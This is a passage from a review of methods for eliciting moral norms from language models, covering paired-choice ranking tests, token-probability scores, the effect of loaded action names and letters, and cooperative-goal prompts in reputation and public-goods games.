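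The researchers used one-sentence descriptions of people violating seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The model had to say which of two violations was morally worse, such as a runner taking a shortcut to win a marathon or a woman throwing her cat across the room. Seven principles make 21 pairs, which the researchers repeated at six levels of severity and in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets altogether.

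They read the probability of each choice directly from the model and applied three tests:

| Test | What a set of choices must satisfy | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | One ranking predicts the more probable choice in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| High certainty | One ranking predicts every choice with a probability of at least 0.9 | 8 of 60 |
| Random utility | The probabilities could come from switching between several rankings | 13 of 60 |

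The first result is better than it looks, because only 0.24 per cent of the possible patterns of 21 choices fit a ranking, and a model choosing at random would almost never pass. Failing the high-certainty test is not a serious fault, since a careful judge might find two wrongs about equally bad.

The order within each pair has a more troubling effect. Reversing it changed the ranking, or the places where the ranking broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may be small, because any difference counted as a change. But in one of Grok's sets, violations of physical care went from the worst of the seven to the second-least bad.

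When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak-utility and random-utility tests, with nearly identical rankings. Gemini passed the random-utility test on its averages although none of its individual sets did. An invented example shows how averaging can create a ranking:

| | Cruelty worse than cheating | Cheating worse than disloyalty | Cruelty worse than disloyalty |
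|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Set 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.525 |

Both sets of paired choices are circular, in opposite directions, so neither fits a ranking. Averaging them still produces one, with cruelty worst and disloyalty least bad. Averaging a norm table over many topics could similarly produce a ranking that doesn't hold for the individual topics.

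Human raters had judged the physical-care violations more severe than the loyalty violations at every level. A model could therefore rank the violations by severity without weighing care against loyalty, so even a stable ranking here might not be a ranking of principles.

### Reading the probabilities of words

Before a model writes a word, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. Researchers can give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "Marta's refusal was", and compare the probabilities of "right" and "wrong" without letting it write anything. The usual score is the difference between their logarithms:

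Δ = log *p*(right) − log *p*(wrong)

If "right" has a probability of 0.02 and "wrong" 0.06, Δ is about −1.1, so the model leans towards "wrong". The score ignores the other 92 per cent of the probability, which belongs to tokens such as "a" or "not", even though the sentence might have continued "not wrong". Wording the sentence so that a verdict is likely to come next should reduce this problem. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses unfinished sentences such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might complete with "justified" or "wrong".

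*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) averages Δ over five pairs of terms, such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable". It then rescales these averages so that the lowest across all topics and countries becomes −1 and the highest +1. This doesn't affect correlations with survey answers, but 0 is no longer neutral. Even if a model favoured the positive term every time, its lowest score would still become −1.

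The wording of the unfinished sentence also determines whose norm the score measures. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) averages results from two templates. One says that something is right or wrong in a country, and the other says that people there believe it is. The average therefore mixes a moral judgment with a belief the model attributes to others.

This method's main advantage is that a single prompt gives a graded result. At temperature zero, Pires and colleagues would record the same "good" whether its probability was 51 or 99 per cent. But a probability of 70 per cent for "good" doesn't mean that 70 per cent of people would approve. Dillion and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' stated estimates of such shares often matched human answers better than token probabilities did.

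Companies with closed models often withhold answer probabilities or reveal only a few. Wasson and colleagues had to exclude Claude for this reason, and could get probabilities for only the five most likely tokens from GPT-5.2. They also switched off reasoning because they couldn't extract the probabilities after a model had reasoned, so their results may not hold when the same models reason before answering.

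When a model doesn't provide answer probabilities, *EvalMORAAL* (2025) estimates them by asking for a single token 20 times and counting how often the target word appears. It adds 1 to the count and divides by 22, so that a word that never appears doesn't get a probability of zero. The lowest possible estimate is therefore 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent, and a word with a true probability of 0.1 per cent will usually get that estimate.

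### One refusal, measured four ways

Suppose again that Jonas, who has a bad reputation, asks Marta for lunch money and she refuses. Each method would turn this into a different question:

| Method | Question for the model | What the answer can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm table | Is Marta good or bad, here and in the three matching cases? | Whether Jonas's reputation changes the verdict | How strongly the model approves or disapproves |
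| Appropriateness rating | How would people in the village rate her refusal, on average? | What the model expects a group to approve of | Whether the model agrees with them |
| Paired choice | Is it worse to refuse Jonas or to lie to him about having no money? | Which act the model judges worse and, over many pairs, whether it has a ranking | Whether either act is wrong at all |
| Token probabilities | Is "right" or "wrong" more likely after "Marta's refusal was"? | How strongly the model leans on one prompt | What it would conclude after reasoning |

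As researchers have used these methods so far, only the norm table can distinguish image scoring from simple standing, because of its matched cases rather than its good-or-bad answers. A low rating for Marta's refusal would fit image scoring, but it would also fit a model that rates all refusals low and rates them slightly higher when the recipient has a bad reputation. Having the model rate the same refusal with a well-regarded Jonas would show which explanation fits. Tateishi and Imada's human participants rated matched cases of this kind. Asking a model for its own rating as well as the village's would also show whether its own judgment follows the norm it predicts.

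## Neutral and loaded names for the same action

A question about Marta's refusal has to name it somehow. Pires and colleagues called it "not help" in every prompt, while Wei and colleagues called the equivalent act "Y" in one set of prompts and "defect" in another. "Y" is neutral because it carries no evaluation, whereas "defect", "steal" and "donate" are loaded because they imply disapproval or approval. When a model rates the same act as acceptable under the name "Y" but wrong under the name "defect", the difference is called semantic bias. Experiments with people give some idea of how large this bias can be and how hard it is to separate from the effect of a change in the facts.

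### How names change what people choose

In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide money with a stranger who has no say. Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, used an extreme form in which the dictator either kept 50 cents or gave all of it to the stranger. They wrote six versions of the instructions that differed only in one verb: steal, take, demand, give, donate or boost. In the "steal" version, the options were "steal from the other participant" and "don't steal". In the "donate" version, they were "donate" and "don't donate". Each version stated what both people would receive, and these amounts never changed.

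Of the 567 people in the final sample, 14.1 per cent gave the money away. The rate was 29.5 per cent when keeping the money was called stealing and 5.0 per cent when giving it away was called boosting the other participant.

Capraro and Vanzo then asked 221 other people how right or wrong each action was. They rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1 and calculated a moral gap for each verb by subtracting the rating of the selfish action from that of the generous one. In the table below, the rates for "steal" and "boost" are published, and the other figures are calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

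| Verb in the instructions | Gave the money away | Moral gap, compared with "boost" |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | 5.0% | 0 |
| Give | about 9% | +0.11 |
| Donate | about 12% | +0.16 |
| Demand | about 15% | +0.28 |
| Take | about 15% | +0.44 |
| Steal | 29.5% | +0.77 |

The two columns rise in the same order. Across all participants, each 0.1 increase in the moral gap multiplied the odds of a generous choice by about 1.25. Capraro and Vanzo conclude that people weigh how right or wrong the options sound against the cost of being generous.

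As one argument for this, they compared the verbs in pairs, first using the verb to predict generosity and then using the moral gap, and found the same significance levels both times. This adds no evidence, because any pair of verbs has only two moral gaps, so the second regression is a rescaled copy of the first and must give the same result. The matching order is better evidence, although it rests on only six verbs. Also, each dictator saw only one version, while the raters saw all six, which may have led them to exaggerate the contrasts.

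Most of the effect comes from "steal", the only verb that differed significantly from all the others. "Give" and "take" did not differ significantly from each other, and several earlier studies also found no difference between giving and taking versions of the game. The choice between everyday verbs may therefore matter much less than whether the verb implies wrongdoing.

"Steal" may also convey who owns the money. People can only steal what belongs to someone else, so the word implies that the 50 cents were the stranger's, while "donate" implies that they were the dictator's. Capraro and Vanzo suggest that the words might affect moral judgments through a sense of ownership. If so, some participants were responding to information about property that only the verb supplied. In ordinary English, "defect" means deserting one's own side, so a reader could similarly infer that the player had an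 obligation, which "Y" doesn't imply.

People seem to have some idea of these effects. In *Playing with words*, Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales (2021) let 332 people in the stranger's position choose which of the six descriptions the dictator would see. They chose "steal" more often than the one-in-six rate expected by chance. In a follow-up study, those who chose "steal" were more likely to expect the money than those who chose "boost".

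Capraro and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that is closer to punitive defection. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People were less likely to reject low offers when the instructions called rejection "payoff reduction" than when they called it "costly punishment". If models respond the same way, the name for withholding help could affect whether they accept it as a sanction.

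The name of the whole game can also affect how people play. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. As Capraro and Vanzo recount, Liberman, Samuels and Ross found in 2004 that people cooperated more when the experimenters called the game the Community Game than when they called it the Wall Street Game.

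Critics pointed out that the name might change what players expect of each other without changing their own values. Someone willing to cooperate with a cooperative partner would then behave differently in the two games. In a later experiment, the effect disappeared when the players moved one after the other, which supports this explanation. The explanation can't account for the effect of "steal", because the outcome of a dictator game doesn't depend on a partner's move.

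### Two models judge an action under two names

Wei and colleagues tested action names on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in their three-player game. Their basic prompt begins by telling the model to act as "an assessment engine" that labels one player's action. It tells the model to consider how the action treats players of different status and what costs and benefits it might have, and not to let any single reason automatically decide the label.

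The prompt then describes the case. In the neutral version, Action X is to "voluntarily shoulder a personal burden to enable a shared group outcome", and Action Y is to do neither. The prompt gives the cost of X and the factor by which the shared outcome grows as more players choose X. It also gives the player's "status tag" (good or bad) and how many of the other two players have good tags. It ends with the action to assess and the question "Is this action acceptable?" The model answers 1 or 0 and adds a reason of at most fifteen words.

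In the loaded version, X becomes "Action C: Cooperate" and Y becomes "Action D: Defect", while the descriptions stay the same. With the basic prompt, the two models each answered the twelve questions 50 times per set of names, giving 2,400 verdicts. Two more prompts, which add background on cooperation, bring the total to 7,200.

With neutral names and the basic prompt, both models came close to image scoring, even though the instructions told them to consider status.

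Wei and colleagues report the same broad pattern with loaded names for all three prompts. Under the basic prompt, the models again showed "a simple cooperative tendency". Changing the names did not turn image scoring into a different norm. They present this as a robustness check and do not calculate how much the two sets of verdicts differ, so verdicts in some of the twelve cases may have shifted moderately.

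The basic prompt is also poorly suited to detecting such a shift. The names "cooperate" and "defect" should make contributing sound better and withholding sound worse. But if a model already rates nearly every contribution as good and nearly every refusal as bad under neutral names, the loaded names can hardly change its verdicts. Any effect should be easier to detect where the neutral version produces mixed verdicts.

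### What the change of names isolates

The two versions of the prompt have a lot in common:

| Part of the prompt | Neutral version | Loaded version |
|---|---|---|
| Name for contributing | X | C, "Cooperate" |
| Name for withholding | Y | D, "Defect" |
| Description of contributing | Voluntarily shouldering a burden for a shared outcome | The same |
| Description of withholding | Not shouldering it and not enabling the outcome | The same |
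| Words for reputation | "Good" tags | The same |
| Action listed first | Contributing | Contributing |

The words "voluntarily" and "shoulder a personal burden" in the description of X already present it as the admirable action, and the description of Y merely negates them. The comparison therefore measures what "cooperate" and "defect" add to an account that already favours contributing. A small effect would not mean the models ignore evaluative language, because both versions contain plenty of it.

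Capraro and Vanzo's instructions were less detailed, giving only the verb and how many cents each person would receive. An equivalent description of the group game would define X as paying 1 unit into a pot, which is then multiplied and split equally among the three players. Adding "cooperate" to that description would be a stronger test of the word's effect.

A model might associate X with cooperation even when the prompt gives only a bare description and neutral names. One that has learned from many texts on game theory could recognise a public goods game from its payoffs, and the phrase "synergy factor" in Wei and colleagues' prompt is a further clue.

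The letters change along with the words, so a difference in results between "X" and "C: Cooperate" could come from the word, the letter C or both. C and D are not neutral for a reader who knows the field, because they are the usual abbreviations for cooperating and defecting.

In the printed prompts, X always stands for contributing and always comes first. Suppose contributing raises approval by *s*, and having the name X instead of Y raises it by *l*. The difference between the two actions is then *s* + *l*. If *l* is large, a model could appear to follow image scoring partly because of the name X. If the letters were exchanged, the difference would be *s* − *l*, and averaging the two versions would leave *s*. The loaded prompts don't separate the two effects, because they replace the letters without exchanging them.

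The status tags are another problem because the basic prompt, as printed, doesn't explain what they mean or how a player got a bad one. Pires and colleagues at least told their models that the bad opinion came from earlier conduct. A judge who doesn't know why a player has a bad tag has little reason to excuse withholding from that player, so the nearly uniform approval of contributing might partly reflect missing information. The prompt also leaves out what the other two players did, so a model has to make an assumption about their actions or ignore them.

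### What fifty repeats can show

If a model's 50 answers to a prompt were independent and it approved half the time, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 0.07. If it approved all 50 times, its true rate of disapproval for that prompt would probably be below 6 per cent. But the models ran at temperature zero, where repeated answers are often identical. Fifty identical answers may contain little more information than one, so these calculations can make the results look more precise than they are.

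More repeats don't show what would happen if the prompt were worded differently. Suppose that a researcher tries *W* wordings and repeats each one *r* times. The variance of the average verdict is then

σ²/*W* + *v*/(*Wr*)

where σ² is the variance between wordings and *v* is the average variance between repeats of the same wording. Increasing *r* reduces only the second term. With one wording, all of σ² remains, however many times the researcher repeats it.

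Suppose half of all reasonable wordings lead a model to approve every time, and the other half lead it to disapprove every time. Fifty repeats of one wording would give a score of either 0 or 1, with an estimated standard error of 0. Asking each of fifty randomly chosen wordings once would give a score near 0.5, with a standard error of 0.07.

The neutral and loaded prompts differ by a few words. If the approval rate for withholding fell from 0.4 to 0.2 when "Y" became "defect", fifty repeats of each prompt could show that the verdicts differ, but not that the meaning of "defect" was responsible, because replacing "Y" with another meaningless letter might have had a similar effect. Experiments in which models play games themselves suggest this is a real possibility.

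### Letters that change a model's moves

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, had a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their prompt listed two letters and the points for each combination, and told the model to reply with one of the letters. It contained no story and no words such as "cooperate". They then measured how likely the model was to cooperate with different pairs of letters, before any training:

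| Letter for cooperating / defecting | First round | After both cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| H / K | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| N / Y | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| I / X | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The model's chance of cooperating in the first round ranged from 12 to 68 per cent depending on which letters named the actions, even though the payoffs were identical. The letters also changed its apparent strategy. With H and K, it cooperated more after mutual cooperation than after mutual defection, so it seemed to reward a cooperative partner. With N and Y, it cooperated more after mutual defection. Perhaps the model associated N and Y with "no" and "yes", but the experiment can't confirm this.

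Garcia Segura and colleagues chose these pairs from 325 combinations to produce players with high, medium and low rates of cooperation, because they needed varied opponents for another experiment. The table shows how much letters can change cooperation rates when someone looks for an effect, and a random pair would probably change them less. The model is also far smaller than GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

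Larger models can favour particular letters too. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated games with two actions, A and B. They drew the payoffs at random, so neither letter consistently stood for cooperation. They estimated from each model's internal activity what it had inferred about its opponent's strategy, then worked out which action would earn more if that inference was right.

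When the best action was A, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9. When the best action was B, its probability was much lower and varied widely. To test whether the models preferred the first option, Sobotka and colleagues listed B before A. The models still gave A extra probability, so the letter mattered more than its position.

Changing the letters hardly affected how accurately the researchers could recover the opponent's strategy from the models' activity. The models apparently understood the game equally well with either set of letters, and the letters interfered when the models chose a move. Stating the inferred strategy in the prompt partly corrected the bias.

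The two experiments show that a letter with no moral meaning can still change what a model does. Neither used X and Y for judging other people's actions, so they don't show that the letters affected Wei and colleagues' results.

### Moral words and stories around a fixed game

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of a Prisoner's Dilemma but kept the payoffs fixed. Two copies of the same model played 30 ten-round games with each version of the instructions. The standard version named the game and called the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". A moralised version asked players whether to "cooperate fairly with the other person" or "exploit the other person for personal gain". A third version described the choice in terms of risk.

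For comparison, Ye and colleagues also varied the layout of a short instruction to play strategically and maximise long-term payoff. They wrote it as prose, as a bulleted list or as a table, with small changes in wording. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions:

| Model | Standard, moralised or risk wording | Layout of the strategic instruction |
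|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19.3 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0 (not significant) | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3 | 77.7 |

The first column gives only an upper limit on the effect of moral language, because the largest difference could involve the risk version. Compared with standard wording, moralised wording changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 19.3 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by at most 3.3. The standard version isn't neutral, since it uses the word "defect" and names a famous game.

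The risk version also misdescribes the risks, in addition to changing the tone. It calls cooperating "safer but vulnerable" and defecting "riskier", but cooperating could earn a player nothing, while defecting always earned at least 1 point. If a model relied on this description, it would be using false information about the game, so a change in its moves wouldn't be due to connotation alone.

For three of the four models, changing the layout of an instruction with nearly the same content (second column) had a much larger effect than changing how the game was described (first column). A researcher who tested only moral wording might have attributed GPT-5.2's 19-point difference to morality without noticing how easily other changes affect that model.

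Repeated play can also magnify small differences. If one copy of a model defects in the first round, the other may retaliate, and cooperation can collapse. When Ye and colleagues switched from prose to bullets, GPT-5.2's cooperation changed by an average of 27.1 points against four opponents with fixed strategies, but by 75.2 points against a copy of itself. Their game may therefore overstate how much wording affects any single decision. DeepSeek V3.2, however, changed less against a copy of itself than against the fixed strategies.

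A story about friends or business partners can have larger effects, though the evidence is weaker. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment by Lorè and Heydari in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 played four games. Each game was presented either as a business meeting between chief executives or as a conversation between friends looking for a compromise. They estimated that cooperation was about 31 percentage points higher in the story about friends.

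Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues estimated that figure from cooperation rates they read off published charts, because they did not have the original data. They reduced every difference by 30 per cent to be cautious, but chose that proportion without estimating the actual error. Without this reduction, the average difference is about 0.44. The models are also several years old.

The average does not show how much the results differed between games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated when the story was about business, but it cooperated in 98.7 per cent of games when the story was about friends. In a game where cooperating was always the most profitable choice, it cooperated every time in both stories. The story seems to have affected GPT-4's choices most when individual and common interests conflicted.

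This is hard to call semantic bias, because many norms depend on relationships. Friends looking for a compromise have different aims and obligations from executives in a negotiation, so a person might reasonably treat them differently even when the payoffs are the same.

### Choosing a move and approving of one

These game experiments measure a model's strategy rather than its norm for judging others. A model in Marta's place decides whether to give up its own money, while a model judging her has no money at stake. The same model can approve of her generosity and still refuse to give when it is the donor, especially under instructions to earn as many points as possible, like those Ye and colleagues used.

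A player's move also depends on what it predicts others will do. If the name "Community Game" leads a model to predict cooperation, the model may cooperate more even if its judgment of what is right hasn't changed. An onlooker judging a completed action has less need for such predictions. Tateishi and Imada's participants also showed different patterns when they rated donors and when they said whom they would help, so judgments and choices can differ in people too.

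When a model has to answer by writing A or B, a preference for writing A directly changes its move. In Wei and colleagues' test, the letters X and Y appear in the question and the model answers 1 or 0, so a preference for writing X can't produce an approving verdict by itself. The letter could still affect how the model reads the action, but the game experiments don't measure that.

Loaded words could instead affect a model's verdicts more than its moves. In Capraro and Vanzo's account, a word first changes how right or wrong an action seems, and the cost of being generous then limits how much behaviour changes. Most people kept the money even when the instructions called this stealing. A judge has no money at stake, so a word that barely changes a model's moves might still change its verdicts considerably.

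None of these model experiments can test this, because each measured either choices or judgments. Capraro and Vanzo measured both, using the same six verbs with separate groups of people. A similar experiment could ask GPT-5 to choose between X and Y in some prompts and to judge a player who chose X or Y in others, then repeat both tasks with "cooperate" and "defect" in place of X and Y.

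## Stating a cooperative goal in the prompt

Both central studies tested the effect of stating a cooperative goal by adding sentences about cooperation to their standard questions, and their results seem to conflict. The verdicts of four models moved towards image scoring when Pires and colleagues told them that the goal was to maximise cooperation, but those of two models moved away from it when Wei and colleagues asked them to favour rules that sustain cooperation and deter free riding. Image scoring condemns every refusal to help.

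### Four added instructions

Pires and colleagues repeated their experiment on Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with one extra sentence in every prompt. The sentence came after the question about the donor and before the request to answer only "good" or "bad". They wrote four such sentences and made a full set of 43,200 prompts with each:

- Universalisation asks the model to consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone formed opinions by the same reasoning.
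- Empathising asks it to consider what it would have done in the donor's situation.
- Signalling asks it to consider whether its opinion clearly rewards cooperative behaviour and discourages uncooperative behaviour.
- Motivation tells it that its opinion can affect whether other people help in future, and that "our goal is to maximize cooperation".

Pires and colleagues call both the signalling and motivation prompts goal-oriented, but only motivation states a goal and leaves the model to work out which verdicts would serve it. Signalling supplies a standard, which is to reward people who help and discourage people who don't. Taken literally, that standard is image scoring. Universalisation mentions cooperation but doesn't say that more of it would be better, and empathising doesn't mention it.

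The universalisation, signalling and motivation prompts all contain the word "cooperation" or "cooperative", which the default prompts don't, so part of their effect could come from the word itself.

The idea of universalisation comes from *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), in which groups of agents run by language models share a resource, such as a stock of fish, that collapses if they take too much. When the researchers told each agent how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink, groups survived an average of four months longer in simulations of up to twelve months. Those agents received the result of the calculation, whereas in the version for judging donors, the model only has to imagine a consequence, and the prompt doesn't explain how opinions affect later helping.

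### How the verdicts changed

Each cell below gives the approval rate for helping a bad recipient, d(BC), followed by the rate for refusing one, d(BD).

| Instruction added | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 / 0.699 | 1.000 / 0.529 | 0.614 / 0.013 | 1.000 / 0.206 |
| Universalisation | 0.466 / 0.432 | 0.999 / 0.470 | 0.006 / 0.000 | 0.999 / 0.151 |
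| Empathising | 0.612 / 0.677 | 1.000 / 0.844 | 0.310 / 0.002 | 1.000 / 0.136 |
| Signalling | 0.641 / 0.297 | 1.000 / 0.367 | 0.318 / 0.000 | 1.000 / 0.153 |
| Motivation | 0.869 / 0.443 | 1.000 / 0.482 | 0.828 / 0.001 | 1.000 / 0.145 |

Stating a cooperative goal changed Gemini's norm the most. Gemini's approval of Marta giving Jonas lunch money despite his bad reputation rose from 62 to 87 per cent, while its approval of her refusing fell from 70 to 44 per cent. The distance between Gemini's norm and image scoring shrank from 0.80 to 0.47.

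Pires and colleagues report that motivation moved all four models towards image scoring. Each model did shift in that direction, but some of the changes are small. Phi-4 and Qwen already approved of everyone who helped a bad recipient, so only their approval of refusals could change, and it fell by 0.047 and 0.061 respectively. Llama already approved of almost no refusals, so its shift was a 0.214 rise in approval for helping bad recipients.

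Signalling lowered approval of refusing a bad recipient in every model. In Gemini, it lowered approval by 0.402, more than motivation did. In Llama, signalling also lowered approval of donors who helped a good recipient, from 0.847 to 0.589, even though the instruction was to reward cooperative behaviour.

Universalisation had a more extreme effect on Llama, whose approval of helping a good recipient fell from 0.847 to 0.018. It called nearly every donor bad, whatever they did. This can't be a stricter version of a cooperative norm, because all of the leading eight approve of helping a good recipient. Perhaps the model answered a different question, such as whether the consequences for cooperation would be good or bad, but we can't tell from the averages.

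The instruction to empathise made Phi-4 judge donors who refused a bad recipient much more favourably, and those who refused a good one slightly less favourably. This brought its norm close to simple standing. Phi-4 declined to answer many of the default questions, so part of the change could come from which questions it answered. Pires and colleagues describe Gemini as moving towards shunning under this instruction, but its approval rates for bad recipients fell by only 0.008 and 0.022.

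The supplement also reports the average effect of each instruction, but some of these averages don't match the individual models' figures. For signalling, the reported average change in d(BC) is −0.144, but the four models' changes average −0.069. Even a correct average can mislead. The average effect of empathising on d(BD) is positive only because of Phi-4, since the other three models' rates fell.

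All four instructions lowered Qwen's approval of refusing a bad recipient, from 0.206 to between 0.136 and 0.153. Pires and colleagues take the small changes as a sign of consistency. But asking the model to imagine itself as the donor had about the same effect as telling it to maximise cooperation, so the content of the instruction seems hardly to have mattered, and any extra sentence might have had a similar effect.

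An irrelevant instruction, such as a reminder to read the story carefully, would have tested whether adding any instruction changes the results. Without that comparison, it is hard to attribute changes of 0.05 or 0.06, including Phi-4's response to motivation, to a cooperative goal. Gemini's changes are so large that adding just any instruction is unlikely to explain them, especially as empathising hardly affected it.

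Qwen 2.5 7B may respond weakly to such instructions in other tasks too. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that the universalisation sentence didn't improve Qwen's results in the fishing task, even though the sentence states the sustainable catch. The Llama 2 models didn't improve either.

### Background knowledge in the group study

Wei and colleagues wrote two enriched versions of their basic prompt that change the opening instructions but keep the question about actions X and Y.

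The "leading eight" prompt summarises what successful norms in two-player games have in common as two principles, "Nice" and "Justice". "Nice" means approving of helping a recipient with a good tag and disapproving of withholding help from one, whatever the actor's own tag. "Justice" means allowing an actor with a good tag to withhold help from a recipient with a bad one, to punish exploitation. The prompt tells the model to treat these principles only as inspiration.

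Unlike the basic prompt, this one also explains that a good tag means earlier approval and a bad tag means earlier disapproval, and that explanation could account for some of the change in verdicts.

The "moral information" prompt describes the model as studying which rules sustain cooperation over time and deter free riding. According to the prompt, verdicts should favour stable contributions, discourage unjustified exploitation and treat participants fairly. But this "does not mean always approve cooperation or always disapprove defections", and withholding from people with a negative status "can be acceptable" if the aim is to deter exploitation.

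With either prompt and either set of action names, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro approved less often when a good player contributed to a group with two bad co-players, and more often when a player withheld from such a group. But when only one co-player was bad, they approved of a good player withholding in only a minority of runs, so they didn't adopt the rule "one bad, halt".

Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving. Another possible explanation is that neither prompt specifies how to treat a group with one good and one bad co-player. Withholding affects both co-players, so "Nice" counts against it and "Justice" counts in its favour. In the moral information prompt, fairness to the good co-player conflicts with the permission to punish the bad one. A model could therefore follow either prompt and still disapprove of withholding.

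The payoffs show why the theory still requires approval. When each contribution of 1 is doubled and split equally among three players, a lone free rider gains 4/3, whereas each player gains 1 if everyone contributes. But if each of the other two players contributes with probability *q*, the free rider gains 4*q*/3 on average, which is less than 1 only if *q* is below 3/4.

A lone free rider in a cooperative population usually meets two players with good reputations. Each of them then has one good co-player and one bad one, so they must withhold cooperation often enough in this situation to make free riding unprofitable. If the norm treated that as bad, good players would lose their good reputations by punishing the free rider.

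That reasoning isn't obvious. Wei and colleagues say that an intuitive extension of the leading eight would have good players withhold when all their co-players are bad, but they found otherwise by searching 262,144 combinations of norm and strategy. The two models' verdicts changed most in this intuitive, all-bad case, where the theory allows either verdict, and too little in the mixed case, where the theory requires approval of withholding.

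### Why the two goals had opposite effects

"Maximise cooperation" doesn't suggest that refusing help could be useful. Marta's refusal to help Jonas is an uncooperative act, so a model that considers only this encounter will count the refusal against the goal. Excusing her makes sense only if the model considers how the prospect of being refused might affect what people like Jonas do next. The motivation sentence hints at this effect by mentioning other people's future choices, but it doesn't mention punishment.

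The moral information prompt partly supplies the answer. It warns against always approving cooperation and always disapproving defection, which is the image scoring rule, though the prompt doesn't name it. The next sentence gives punitive defection as an acceptable exception. If a model then approves of punitive defection more often, it may only be following that sentence, so the result is weak evidence that the model worked out from the goal that punishment would help.

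The enriched prompt also contains loaded language, even when the actions are labelled X and Y to avoid it. Its opening instructions refer to "cooperation", "free riding", "exploitation" and "defections", and a model can easily match each word to the action it describes.

The effect of an instruction also depends on the model's starting norm. Gemini 1.5 Pro approved of refusing a bad recipient in 70 per cent of versions, so its norm could move much closer to image scoring. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were already close to image scoring under the basic prompt, so any instruction that changed their verdicts substantially had to move them away from it.

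Several other differences prevent a clean comparison:

| | Motivation instruction | Moral information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Others in the interaction | One recipient | Two co-players |
| Reputation of the person judged | Not given | Given |
| Question | Is the donor good or bad? | Is the action acceptable? |
| Names of the actions | "Help" and "not help" | X and Y, or "cooperate" and "defect" |
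| Answer | One word | 1 or 0, with a short reason, in a fixed data format |
| Position of the added text | After the question | In the opening instructions |
| Prompts behind each entry | 10,800 versions of the story | One situation, repeated 50 times |

The two results can therefore both be right. To find out how much the wording contributed, a researcher could delete two sentences from the moral information prompt, the warning and the permission to withhold, and leave the rest unchanged. If GPT-5 still approved more often of withholding from bad co-players, the goal would be a more likely cause. Adding the same two sentences to the motivation instruction would test whether they can reverse its effect on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

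*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) compares versions of the instructions given to models playing a game in which a group tries to reach a shared contribution target. One version is worded neutrally. Another keeps that wording but adds an opening statement that only the player's own final payoff matters. Comparing these two isolates the effect of the goal statement much better than comparing separately written prompts would.

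### Eliciting, steering and deriving a norm

Researchers may add a goal to a prompt for different purposes. To elicit a model's norm, they ask for verdicts without telling it which standard to use. To steer the model, they give it a standard and check how closely its verdicts follow that standard. To test whether the model can derive a norm, they give it only an aim and check whether the rule it arrives at would serve that aim.

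Elicited, steered and derived norms are also evaluated differently. An elicited norm has no correct answer, while a steered norm can be compared with the one in the instructions and a derived norm with the one that is best under the theory. Which norm is best under the theory depends on conditions that the prompt has to state, such as whether onlookers share their opinions of each person. The motivation sentence doesn't state these conditions, so it isn't a fair test of derivation.

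A model's default norm is a poor guide to how well it can apply another one. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism. They then tested which side the models chose without instructions, and whether the models could follow either side when told to. The trained side soon dominated the default answers, and with further training the models became worse at following the other side.

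Dierking and colleagues also asked the models which of two answers expressed a given view. In most cases where a model failed to give the right answer when instructed, it also failed to recognise it, which suggests that it lacked the ability to follow the instruction rather than having the ability and not using it. Brief training on the recognition questions raised the Llama models' success at following instructions to take either side from near zero to over 90 per cent, while their defaults stayed largely the same. The recognition questions and the instructions were worded similarly, which may have made this improvement easier.

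The same test would help explain why the verdicts of a model like Qwen 2.5 7B hardly respond to instructions. A researcher could describe stern judging in plain words and tell the model to judge Marta by that rule. If it still approved when she gave Jonas the money, the researcher could ask which verdict the rule requires. A correct answer would show that the model could work out what the rule requires but hadn't applied it.

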